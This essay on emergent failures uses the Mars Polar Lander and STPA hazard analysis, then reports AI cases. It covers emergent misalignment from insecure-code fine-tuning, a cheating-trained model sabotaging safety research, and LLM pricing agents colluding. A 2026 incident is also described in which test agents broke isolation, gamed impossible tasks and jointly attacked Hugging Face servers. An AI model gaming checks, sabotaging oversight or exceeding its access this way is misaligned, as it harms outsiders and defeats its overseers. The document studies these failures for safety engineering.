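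On 3 December 1999, the Mars Polar Lander stopped transmitting, as planned, just before it was due to enter the Martian atmosphere, and NASA never heard from it again. JPL's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander* (2000), by a review board at the NASA laboratory that managed the mission, concludes that the engines probably shut down too early. The lander sent no data during its descent, so the board could not rule out other causes, but it had little doubt about this one.

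The lander had a magnetic sensor in each of its three legs to detect contact with the ground. The engines had to stop within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because otherwise they might tip the lander over. JPL reconstructs what probably happened:

1. About 1,500 metres up, the legs swung out into position. The jolt made at least one sensor give a false touchdown signal. In tests, these signals typically lasted between 5 and 33 milliseconds.
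2. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown if two readings in a row were positive. A false signal of 20 milliseconds or more would always produce such a record.
3. About a minute later, at 40 metres, the software checked for sensors that were stuck in the "on" position. The false signal had ended by then, so the sensor passed.
4. The software then consulted its record, which nothing had reset, and shut the engines down.
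5. The lander fell the remaining 40 metres and hit the ground at about 22 metres per second, or 50 miles an hour.

Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to one that starts with a broken part. The legs normally produced brief false signals. The programmers had been told that such signals meant touchdown, and their software did what its requirements specified. Better-made legs or more careful coding of the requirements would not have saved the lander.

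According to JPL's account, the requirements for the whole lander included a rule against using the sensor data above a certain height, initially 12 metres and later 40. Engineers left this rule out of the separate specification for the software, so the software met its own specification but violated the lander's. Leveson is right that neither the legs nor the software failed by the standards their makers had received, but the software's specification was incomplete because of an ordinary mistake.

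The loss was probably emergent in the narrow sense for a programmer who had only the software specification, but the project as a whole had much more information. A leg test in June 1997 had revealed the false signals. Two weeks later, engineers reviewed the touchdown code line by line without considering them, and the engineer responsible for the sensors did not attend. Anyone with the test result, the lander's requirements and the code could have predicted the failure, so for the project it was an oversight. The team preparing the next lander fixed the problem by adding one line of code to reset the record.

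### When two safe pairs make an unsafe three

Rushby, whose term "emergent misbehaviour" covers failures like this one, describes how a system can go wrong even after engineers have verified its parts. Let A‖B mean that A and B run together, and let ⊢ mean "guarantees". Then all three of these can be true:

- A‖B ⊢ P
- A‖C ⊢ Q
- A‖B‖C ⊬ P

A with B guarantees property P, and A with C guarantees property Q, but A, B and C together do not guarantee P.

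Suppose a company sets two requirements for its AI assistant. No customer's details may leave the company, and staff must get correct answers to questions about customers. With only an email tool, the assistant meets the first requirement, because it has no details to reveal. With only the customer database, it meets the second. With both, it may look up a customer's address and send it to an outsider who writes to ask for it, even though both tools are working correctly.

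Testing every pair of components would not have revealed this problem, because it arises only when all three are combined. A system with ten components has 45 pairs, 120 groups of three, and 1,013 groups of two or more. Rushby says that such problems are why the American aviation authority certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

Rushby calls these failures unanticipated interactions, or overlooked assumptions. He also describes failures from unanticipated requirements, in which engineers verify P, Q and R but the system violates another property, S, that nobody thought to check. For example, the company might discover that its assistant answers customers who write fluent English much sooner than other customers. Engineers could easily have found this if they had thought to test for it. Rushby suggests that people often miss S because they need the vocabulary of the whole system to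 state it. In this example, S is fairness to all customers, which the manual for an email tool does not mention.

Engineers need to look at more combinations of parts to find unanticipated interactions, whereas finding unanticipated requirements means asking more people, including customers, what they would object to.

Rushby also mentions a proposal by Vinerbi, Bondavalli and Lollini to record ignorance as part of a system's requirements. Engineers rate their ignorance of each component as low, medium or high, then combine the ratings according to set rules. If the total is too high, they consider replacing the component they understand least with a simpler, better understood one. In most AI products that component would be the language model, and the exercise would at least make a company ask whether a task needs one.

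### Dividing a safety goal among the parts

Engineers usually deal with a complicated goal by giving each team a piece of it. Black and Koopman (2009), in *System safety as an emergent property in composite systems*, point out that this is difficult for safety. A self-driving car must avoid collisions, but as Rushby notes in describing their work, the word "collision" means nothing to a brake. They suggest looking for goals that do make sense for each component and that add up to the goal for the whole. They allow for an unknown remainder, X:

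G is equivalent to G₁ and G₂ and … and Gₙ and X

G is the goal for the car, each numbered G is the goal for one component, and X is whatever else has to be true for the car to avoid collisions. The engineers then try to make X as small as possible.

A simple calculation shows what X might contain. Suppose a car's tyres can supply at most 10 units of grip. Hard braking needs 8 units and a sharp turn also needs 8, so the brakes and the steering each pass their tests. But the two forces act at right angles, so braking hard in a sharp turn needs √(8² + 8²), or about 11.3 units, and the car skids. Once somebody notices this, they can add the goal "keep the combined force below 10", which makes X smaller.

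Black and Koopman tried their method on a partly automated car, with software that monitored the goals of both the components and the whole vehicle. The component monitors detected some violations of the vehicle's safety goals but missed others. X was therefore not empty, though the component goals were still useful.

Rushby thinks the proposal takes too simple a view of how local goals combine when components interact. In *Composing Safe Systems*, he describes an alternative in which each component's guarantee is conditional on an assumption about the rest of the system. For the Mars Polar Lander, the guarantee might have been: "The engines will run until touchdown, assuming that two positive readings in a row occur only at touchdown." An engineer who had seen the leg test would have known at once that the assumption was false. People can still fail to notice what they are assuming, but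 with this method they have somewhere to write down the assumptions they do notice.

### Searching for hazards with STPA

Hazard analysis is a systematic search, before an accident, for ways a system could cause harm. Leveson's method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), covers harmful interactions as well as broken parts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes the method's four stages, which we can apply to the shop that uses a language model to handle refunds.

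The analysts first list the losses they want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. One possible loss is money, and one hazard is that the agent pays people who are owed nothing. The analysts then restate that hazard as a constraint that the agent must not make such payments.

They then draw the control structure, a diagram that shows who or what instructs each part of the system and what information comes back. In the shop, a manager can suspend the agent, the agent instructs the payment system, and the manager gets a weekly report of how much the agent has paid out.

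In the third stage, they take each instruction in the diagram and ask how it could be unsafe in four situations. For "the manager suspends the agent", the answers might be:

| Situation | How it could cause harm |
|---|---|
| The manager doesn't give the instruction | The agent goes on paying false claims |
| The manager gives it when it causes harm | Customers get no refunds during a product recall |
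| The manager gives it at the wrong time | The agent has already paid false claims for six days |
| The suspension lasts for the wrong length of time | The agent restarts before anyone has fixed the fault |

Finally, the analysts ask how each of these could happen. The manager might act six days late because the report is weekly. The report, the payment system and the manager would all be working as the shop expects. The remedy might be a daily report, or automatically suspending the agent when total refunds reach a limit.

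The third stage is tedious but valuable, partly because it raises many questions that nobody would think of in a meeting. A diagram with 24 instructions produces 96 questions. Mylius reports a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time on STPA for five months. The study concluded that their findings "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents" if they had done the work at the start.

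STPA can still miss anything absent from the diagram. If the shop's analysts don't know that some customers use their own agents to write complaints, they won't ask what happens when a customer's agent negotiates with the shop's. They also have to know which losses to list, so they could miss an unanticipated requirement at the first stage.

### What analyses of frontier AI have found

Mylius applied STPA to a published outline of a safety case for an AI agent. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. He started from the safety frameworks published by the most advanced AI developers, which mention workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts. As of 2025, he found no detailed description in them of a systematic method for identifying hazards.

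He argues that a safety case built on an unsystematic search can't give much assurance, because nobody can be confident that the search found all the important hazards. This seems right, since even an argument that deals perfectly with 12 hazards gives little assurance if there were 18.

His main finding is that STPA can identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis may miss. He recommends using it to supplement developers' existing tests and emergency procedures, or to check them for gaps. Analysts can use it without understanding the model's internals, because it treats the model as one controller among others and covers the people and software around it. Earlier researchers had also recommended STPA for AI or tried it on narrower systems.

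The finding is promising but modest, because "may miss" is weaker than "does miss". A better test would give the same AI system to two equally experienced teams, ask only one to use STPA, and compare both lists of hazards with what later went wrong.

Mylius also suggests that language models could do more of a systematic analysis, which would save experts' time. This would suit the repetitive third stage. Letting a model decide which losses and influences belong in the analysis would be riskier, especially if the system under study contains a similar model, since both might miss the same problems.

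### Removing, separating and monitoring

Leveson recommends that engineers eliminate a hazard if they can, make it rarer if they can't, and rely on limiting the damage only as a last resort. For example, hospital staff sometimes connect a tube to the wrong line, which can send liquid food into a vein. Connectors that don't fit each other prevent this, while a rule telling nurses to check the tubes only makes it less common.

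Rushby recommends removing functions that a system doesn't need. This works well if engineers know which functions are unnecessary and can remove them. They can easily remove an agent's access to a payment system, but not its ability to write a persuasive lie, because no separate part of the network contains that ability. They can instruct the agent not to lie, but it will still be able to.

Engineers can also separate components so that one can't overwrite another's memory or use up all the computing time. For this to work, they have to know every way the components can affect each other, and some of those ways involve the outside world. Rushby's example is Concorde, whose tyres and fuel tanks belonged to different systems. In 2000, a tyre burst on take-off and the debris led to a ruptured tank, a fire and a fatal crash. Two agents with separate memories can still influence each other if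 both read and edit the same web page.

A monitor watches a system while it runs and intervenes if something goes wrong. Rushby points out that a very simple monitor might be perfect, and gives a rough rule for combining the main system's reliability with the chance that the monitor is perfect. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden payment in one task out of 1,000, and the monitor has a 1% chance of being flawed. Even if a flawed monitor stopped nothing, the chance of a forbidden payment in any one task would be one in 100,000.

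This calculation covers only what the monitor checks. The Mars Polar Lander's check for stuck sensors at 40 metres was a monitor of sorts. It correctly found that no sensor was stuck, but it didn't check the stored touchdown record, which contained the error. Rushby therefore advises engineers to monitor their assumptions as well as the components' behaviour. A program that compared the touchdown record with the radar could have detected that the record showed a landing while the lander was still 40 metres up.

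### Testing, releasing in stages and recovering

Testing the assembled system can reveal interactions nobody has thought of, if the test conditions are realistic. JPL reports that in June 1998 engineers deployed the lander's legs with the touchdown software running. This test might well have exposed the fault, but an error in a drawing had led them to wire the sensors wrongly, so no signal got through. They corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing up on the lander's feet, but never repeated the deployment. The fault was discovered only after the lander was lost, when an engineer testing the next lander was too early in pressing a button that simulated touchdown. He released the button and was surprised when the engines later shut down early.

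Developers can also release a system to a few users first. This helps with failures that are fairly common and do limited harm, but a small trial will probably miss rare ones. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 conversations has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a trial of 1,000. A small trial is even less useful for failures that need many users or many copies of an agent, because those conditions don't exist yet.

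Finally, engineers can design a system to recover from failures that they didn't foresee. Rushby connects this with the sociologist Charles Perrow's book *Normal Accidents*, and recommends reducing complicated interactions and tight coupling, both of which Perrow considered dangerous. When coupling is tight, trouble in one part quickly spreads to others. A shop that holds each refund for 24 hours loosens the coupling between its agent and its bank account.

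Rushby also suggests giving components more freedom to pursue their goals when conditions change, but warns that clever components may frustrate the goals of the whole system. He cites the pilots' actions on Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Leveson stresses that operators can step in only if the system gives them accurate and timely information about its state. Even then, they can reverse some actions, such as a refund, but not others, such as the publication of a customer's medical records.

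### What each sense would have an engineer do

These remedies are not equally useful for every kind of emergence. The following table gives the most sensible response to a worrying behaviour, on the supposition that it really is emergent in the sense named:

| Sense of "emergent" | What an engineer should do |
|---|---|
| Irreducible novelty (strong emergence) | Don't build the system, or confine it within limits that don't depend on predicting it |
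| Derivable only by running the system (weak emergence) | Stop looking for a formula, and run as many realistic simulations as the budget allows |
| Not reliably predictable in practice (the narrow sense) | Find out which missing fact would have made the forecast succeed, obtain it and forecast again |
| A new level of description | Find the summary variables, monitor them and learn when they stop being reliable |
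| A sudden gain with scale (emergent ability) | Test every new model afresh, and don't assume that a smaller model's safety results still apply |
| A property of the whole (Leveson's sense) | Analyse the interactions and impose constraints on them |

The narrow sense of "emergence" gives an engineer the most specific work to do. If nobody could have predicted a failure from the software specification, the engineer can ask what other information would have been needed. For the Mars Polar Lander, it was a test report from June 1997. For the assistant with the email tool and the database, it is a test with all three connected.

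Strong emergence gives an engineer almost nothing to investigate. If nobody could deduce a behaviour from complete knowledge of the parts, learning more about the parts will not help, and neither STPA nor a conditional guarantee will reveal the behaviour. Suppose that some new power appeared whenever an agent and its safety software ran together. Nobody could then trust the safety software to follow its own rules, because the new power would affect it too. Any limits on the system would have to lie outside it, such as a missing network connection or a switch that cuts the electricity.

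A believer in strong emergence could still learn by observation. Broad's chemist had to examine silver chloride to discover its properties, but could then rely on the next sample having the same ones. This would be little help with AI products, since each new model, tool or group of users creates a different system, which the believer would have to observe from scratch.

### When the unknown remainder is large

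Someone might argue that engineers should act as though strong emergence were true, even if it isn't, because a failure does the same harm whether it was impossible to deduce or merely too hard to deduce before release. Rushby attributes emergent misbehaviour to ignorance, but he says that widespread misbehaviour of this kind seems inevitable because people now build systems from components they don't fully understand. The IET, a British professional body for engineers, says in its briefing *Safely managing the emergent properties of complex systems* that nobody can claim confidence in a complex system's safety without understanding its emergent properties.

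This argument is good when X is large and the possible loss is severe. Leveson, who does not believe in mysterious powers, says that the best way to enforce a safety constraint is sometimes not to build the system, or to keep it switched off. Her example is a nuclear bomb, which can't detonate by accident if it is never built.

The reason for caution still matters, because it determines when the caution can end. If a company holds back an agent because its behaviour is supposedly irreducible, no discovery about the agent's parts could justify releasing it. But if the reason is that X is large, the company can try to reduce X and check whether it has succeeded. Although nobody can measure the unknown directly, Black and Koopman's two levels of monitoring suggest a way to detect some of it. Suppose that in a year of trials, the monitors for a whole car record 20 near-collisions, and the component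 monitors detect only 14 of them. The other six must involve something that the component goals leave out. Six is a minimum, since there may be other dangers that didn't arise that year. But if the number falls to one as engineers add new goals, they have some reason to think they are making progress.

How large an X we can tolerate depends on what is at stake. An agent that recommends novels can surprise its makers every day without doing much harm. For an agent that controls a city's water supply, even a small X would be a good reason to keep a person in charge of the valves.

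### The danger of a completed checklist

The opposite worry is that the narrow sense makes engineers overconfident. It encourages them to think of the unknown as a list of missing facts, so they tend to feel safe once they have found every fact on the list.

Ten weeks before the Mars Polar Lander was due to land, NASA lost another Mars spacecraft, so JPL formed a team of more than 50 senior experts to look for anything that could go wrong with the lander. Their fault tree, a diagram that works backwards from a disaster to its possible causes, included a premature signal from the touchdown sensors. The experts asked the contractor about this danger, and its account of how it had designed and tested the software left them with no remaining concerns. The account was wrong because the software didn't work as intended.

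Leveson thinks that most major accidents result from the overconfidence that usually comes with success. When nothing goes wrong for a while, people believe the risk has fallen, even though it hasn't, and they may start to take shortcuts. She also describes organisations that rewarded the groups with the fewest accidents. People then hid small problems instead of reporting them, so nobody investigated those problems and serious accidents increased.

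So the narrow sense is safe to use only with precautions. An answer such as "the software ignores false signals" should count as a forecast that somebody still has to test, preferably somebody who didn't write the software. Successful forecasts are also a poor reason to remove an outer limit that causes little trouble. If the shop's agent has made no serious mistakes in a year, a cap on daily refunds has cost the shop almost nothing, and it will still limit losses when customers discover a trick that nobody forecast.

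## AI systems whose behaviour was not foreseen from their parts

Investigators could say a good deal about the loss of the Mars Polar Lander because they had its specifications, knew what its engineers had expected and could reconstruct what probably happened. Researchers have collected similar evidence about several AI systems. For each system, we can ask what people knew about its parts, what they expected it to do, what it did, whether anyone has since explained its behaviour, and whether anything suggests that the behaviour was unpredictable in principle.

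### Bad code and unrelated malice

Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a fairly small set of examples. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which users asked for help with ordinary Python code. The replies contained security flaws and didn't mention them.

The journal Nature published the study in January 2026. According to a summary by Nature Asia, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect. But it also gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to a selected set of questions unrelated to code. One answer was that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions. The researchers called the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model acts against the interests or intentions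 of the people it is supposed to serve.

They then changed the training data to find out what was responsible. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning*, Evans explains that the effect disappeared when they replaced the flawed code with secure code. It also mostly disappeared when they kept the flawed code but had the users ask for it, for example because they were taking a class in computer security. So it mattered that the replies in the training data deceived a trusting user, not just that the code was flawed.

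Before publishing, Evans's team also tested whether researchers would have predicted this. They gave them a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. Evans, quoted in Boing Boing's *Emergent misalignment* (2025), reports that the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mention of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

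After publication, some people said the result was obvious. *On emergent misalignment* reproduces one such comment, that a model trained to undermine people's interests in one area would naturally do so in others. Evans answered by citing the survey, which is a good answer because people tend to overestimate how well they would have predicted something they already know. But Evans himself calls it "a little survey", and rating a result as surprising is not the same as making a serious forecast. A team with a modest budget could have fine-tuned a copy of the model and asked it about something other than code.

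### A character rather than a habit

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, repeated the experiment at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. Models became broadly misaligned after training on incorrect answers, but not after training on correct answers to the same questions. The effect also appeared in a reasoning model that received higher scores for wrong answers without being shown any. Some of the models trained this way wrote in their reasoning that they were adopting a "bad boy persona".

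To see what had changed inside GPT-4o, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They went through these steps:

1. They measured 2.1 million features before and after fine-tuning, and picked out 1,000 whose activity had risen a lot.
2. They strengthened each of these in the original model to see which ones made it give misaligned answers.
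3. They weakened the most promising ones in the misaligned models to see whether the bad answers became rarer.
4. They looked for the texts that activated each remaining feature most strongly.

Ten features had strong effects in both directions. The strongest responded to quotations from morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. They suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of characters from its original training text. The fine-tuning rewarded flawed code, and strengthening a malicious character made such code more likely, but it also made the character's other behaviour more likely.

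A simple calculation shows why a model might become malicious in general more easily than it learns one bad habit. Suppose that the original training text contains 100 thoroughly malicious characters for every one who sabotages code but is otherwise kind. Both kinds fit the 6,000 examples equally well, so the odds remain 100 to 1 in favour of the thoroughly malicious kind. If the users ask for flawed code for a class, as in the control, a helpful teacher fits the examples too, and helpful teachers are much more common than villains. The ratio is invented, and a neural network doesn't explicitly calculate such odds, but the reasoning fits both the main result and the control.

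The toxic persona feature could also serve as an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples in different proportions and found no misaligned answers in their tests until incorrect examples made up at least 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code. But the feature was noticeably more active when only 5% of the examples were incorrect. A developer who monitored it could therefore have found a problem that the ordinary tests missed.

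The model was surprisingly easy to repair. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, only 0.1% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on correct health advice instead reduced the figure to 0.5%, but that model was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code.

Later work gives some reason for caution. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found at first that a few good examples could undo the misalignment, but traced most of this effect to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. After removing that difference, the researchers could make models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. Wang and colleagues have stronger evidence for their features, because changing the features changed the behaviour. But they knew in advance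 which misbehaviour to look for, and they say finding an unknown one would be harder.

### How much one can now predict

By 2026, readers of this research could predict that training a model to deceive users in one area might make it worse in others, but it was still difficult to predict how much worse. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested models fine-tuned on harmful advice about medicine, finance and sport. *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) instead used non-malicious data about tastes, and cited an earlier result for insecure code.

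| Training data | Misaligned answers | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | about 20% | Nature Asia |
| Insecure code, in another study | 4.0% | *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* |
| Medical advice | 26.8% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Financial advice | 34.5% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
| Sports advice | 27.3% | *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* |
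| Aesthetic preferences | 5.9% | *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* |
| Scatological preferences | 4.5% | *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* |

These figures come from different models, questions and scoring rules, so we can't use them to rank the datasets. They show that a forecast based on another study's rate could easily be wrong by a factor of five. The last two rows also suggest that it may not be enough for developers to check their data only for malicious content.

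Even an accurate forecast of the overall rate of misbehaviour may not be enough. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) finds that models with similar rates can misbehave in different ways, and that one kind of behaviour can change a lot even when the overall rate is low. A company that runs a medical helpline needs to know about dangerous advice in particular, so it should forecast that separately.

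Researchers have begun to find factors that would improve such forecasts. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spreads more widely from tasks that the model had already learned to do well. That result comes from six tasks in an artificial dataset, but a developer can measure how well a model does a task before fine-tuning, so it might help to identify risky data in advance.

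Evans says that nobody can yet fully explain why the effect occurs in some models and not others, and that repeating the same training produces models that are misaligned to different degrees. None of this suggests that the behaviour was unpredictable in principle. One could detect it early by looking inside the network, which would be strange if it were unpredictable in that sense.

The effect also occurs outside artificial data. Evans describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained a version of its model Claude on programming tasks, some of which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it began to behave badly in ways unrelated to programming. When the researchers used it to help with safety research, it sometimes tried to sabotage the work.

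### Pricing agents that avoid price wars

Emergent misalignment arose in single models, from a combination of a model and its training data. Other unforeseen behaviour arises when agents interact. The two Amazon booksellers used fixed rules to set prices, but a seller can now let a language model set them and just tell it to make money.

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, studied what happens when two sellers do this. Their simulated firms sell similar products, which cost 1 unit of currency each to make. From the demand formula that they give, we can calculate the profit that each firm would make in one period at various prices:

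| Prices | First firm's profit | Second firm's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge 1.47 | 22 | 22 |
| Both charge 1.93 | 34 | 34 |
| The first charges 1.66 and the second 1.93 | 41 | 20 |

Economists call the prices in the first row the Bertrand–Nash equilibrium, because neither firm could do better by changing only its own price. A monopolist who owned both firms would choose the prices in the second row. Two independent firms would also prefer those prices, but they may not keep them, because either firm could gain by undercutting the other, as the third row shows. A firm might not undercut if it expected its rival to cut prices in response.

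Each firm in the experiment used a separate agent based on GPT-4. Each agent received both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. It was not told the demand formula or that its rival was a computer program, and the agents could communicate only through their prices. Their main instruction was to maximise long-run profit, and it didn't mention cooperating with the rival or avoiding price wars.

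The researchers ran the market 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 periods per run. One prompt repeated that profit was the main goal, while the other included the fact that a lower price usually means more sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but the prompt that emphasised profit led to much higher prices and brought the firms' combined profit close to what a monopolist would earn. A shop manager could easily choose between these prompts without realising that the choice affected customers.

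High prices alone don't show that the agents were avoiding competition, because they might just have been bad at setting prices. Some runs even ended with prices above the monopoly level, which helps neither firm. But Fish and colleagues chose GPT-4 because it did best in a test with only one seller, so incompetence probably doesn't fully explain the high prices.

They also looked for a cause in the agents' written plans. Only 239 of 88,419 sentences mentioned a price war, though 221 of those seemed to be about avoiding one. Because this is weak evidence by itself, the researchers ran a better test. They returned to early points in the runs, replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose its prices again. It set substantially higher prices than before. The agents also tended to respond to a rival's price cut by cutting their own prices for several periods,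 so expecting retaliation would have been reasonable.

This explains part of the behaviour, but nobody knows what in GPT-4's training made it tend to avoid price wars. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a much newer model, and for firms that differ in demand or use different pricing agents.

*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), a follow-up to the study by Fish and colleagues, traces the concern about such collusion to earlier work by economists and regulators. In 2020 Calvano and colleagues showed that programs using Q-learning, an older method of learning by trial and error, could also learn to keep prices high in this kind of market. Those programs needed long and expensive training, so it was unclear whether real firms would ever use them, but Fish and colleagues removed that reason for doubt.

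A company whose agents keep prices high therefore can't defend itself by saying that nobody could have imagined they would. Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad, a US Justice Department official, who said in 2026 that "'The model did it' is not compliance."

### When a group is more than many agents

Two agents that keep prices high may be coordinating, or each may be following its own cautious policy. The difference is harder to see in larger groups. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes measuring it by mathematically separating different kinds of information.

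One kind is redundancy, which is information that several agents each have. Another is synergy, which is information that comes only from considering agents together. The secret split between Anna and Ben is an extreme example of synergy, since neither share revealed anything alone. Riedl looked for synergy in the information that different agents' current actions give about what the group does next.

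He tested groups of ten agents on a guessing game. Each agent picks a number, and the group wins if the numbers add up to a hidden target. The agents don't know the size of the group or each other's guesses, and after each round they learn only whether the total was too high or too low.

The game is harder than it sounds because the agents share a goal but have to behave differently from one another to reach it. Suppose the target is 400 and the guesses add up to 430. If all ten agents lower their guesses by 5, the total falls to 380, which is too low. If they then all raise their guesses by 5, it returns to 430, and this can go on for ever. If four of the agents had kept their guesses the same and the other six had lowered theirs by 5, the total would have been 400.

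*Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) reviews Riedl's results. Groups with no special instructions had plenty of synergy over time, but the agents did little to align their guesses. In other groups, Riedl gave the agents different personas, which led them to take on more stable roles. When he also told them to think about what the others might do, their roles became complementary. Synergy and redundancy predicted success only in combination (p = 0.014).

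This makes claims about groups, such as "the agents worked as a team", easier to check because one can measure them. But synergy differs from emergence in the narrow sense. Anyone who knew that all ten agents would change their guesses by 5 could predict the endless alternation between 430 and 380. Riedl also told some of the agents to think about one another, so a forecaster who had read those instructions would have had some reason to expect better coordination.

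*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) examines what can go wrong when many agents interact. Agents may fail to coordinate even though they want the same thing, come into conflict because they want different things, or cooperate when people want them to compete, as with pricing software at German petrol stations. The paper also lists conditions that make such failures more likely, including "emergent agency", in which a group of agents comes to have goals or abilities that its members lack. The list makes it harder to say after a failure that nobody had thought of that kind, but a developer can't use it to learn how likely a failure is in a particular system.

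### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once to test how well they could exploit flaws in software. Each agent had its own task and computing environment, and OpenAI intended to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, describes what happened instead in its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its investigators spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research.

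On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message where other agents could find it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they could run their own code on 41 of the company's servers.

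METR traces this to an ordinary defect in the test. An estimated 30% to 40% of the tasks were unintentionally impossible to do in the required way. Many agents given these tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. They soon found one, but their written reasoning shows that they expected a further check on how they had reached their answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn more about this check, which OpenAI had never set up.

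The agents shared tips, and one of them sent hundreds of assignments to others. Some ran experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the rest useful information. METR thinks the group achieved things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have, even with much more time. Hammond and colleagues had this sort of behaviour in mind when they wrote about emergent agency.

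There had been earlier signs of this behaviour, however. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. On 4 July, the agents' activity broke an internal service that they shared, and OpenAI began a security investigation. On 6 July it replaced the service, which deleted the messages agents had left there, and on 7 July it approved new experiments. OpenAI later admitted that "some early signals identified in this report could have triggered an earlier response".

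One researcher also told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in some situations. This may help explain why they responded so readily to one another's requests, but METR had not agreed to investigate how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators also relied heavily on other AI agents to read the roughly 1,300 transcripts, many of them extremely long. They warn that the agents reading the transcripts made mistakes, some of which the investigators probably missed.

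OpenAI concluded that the Hugging Face incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company says the models were working under reduced safeguards. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the safeguards on its public products would have recognised the activity as unsafe. If so, OpenAI already had safeguards that could have flagged the activity but was not applying them to these models.

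### Which of these behaviours were emergent?

The answer depends on which part of each case one asks about and on what the forecaster knew:

| Behaviour | Was the kind of behaviour foreseeable? | Was it emergent in the narrow sense? |
|---|---|---|
| Broad misalignment after training on insecure code, in early 2025 | Most experts apparently didn't foresee it | Probably, for someone who had only the model and the training data |
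| High prices set by language models | Yes, from work on older algorithms | Perhaps, as regards how high they were and how much the wording of the prompt mattered |
| Isolated agents communicating in July 2026 | Yes, from what OpenAI had seen since May | No |
| Hundreds of agents jointly attacking another company | Partly | Possibly, as regards the scale and organisation |

Emergent misalignment is the best candidate for unforeseen behaviour, because it is the only case in which researchers recorded other people's expectations before revealing the result. But it stopped being emergent once someone asked the finished model a few questions about subjects other than code, and a company that sold such a model without asking any would have been careless.

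The conclusion about the pricing agents is less certain because nobody is known to have forecast their behaviour from the same prompts and market. Economists who haven't read the paper could still do so fairly easily.

The communication between OpenAI's agents resulted from a simple misconfiguration. According to METR, the shared service was not explicitly designed to keep its users apart, so an engineer could have learned from its specification that the agents might not be isolated. The impossible tasks were likewise due to a fault in one component of the test, and the spectacular consequences do not make either problem emergent.

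The attack is harder to classify. Someone who knew about the shared service, the impossible tasks and the earlier message boards could have predicted that agents would again share ways to cheat. They could also have foreseen that agents with hacking skills and reduced safeguards might harm an outsider. They may not have expected 700 agents to organise themselves into teams and attack the same company.

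None of these cases supports strong emergence. Each behaviour became easier to predict as people learned more about the parts, such as a feature inside GPT-4o, the plans of a pricing agent or the tasks in a cybersecurity test.

Nobody has published a forecast made before the July experiments began, so we can't tell how badly OpenAI's staff would have underestimated the attack. But they could have protected Hugging Face without knowing how many agents would join in, by cutting the agents off from one another and from the internet.
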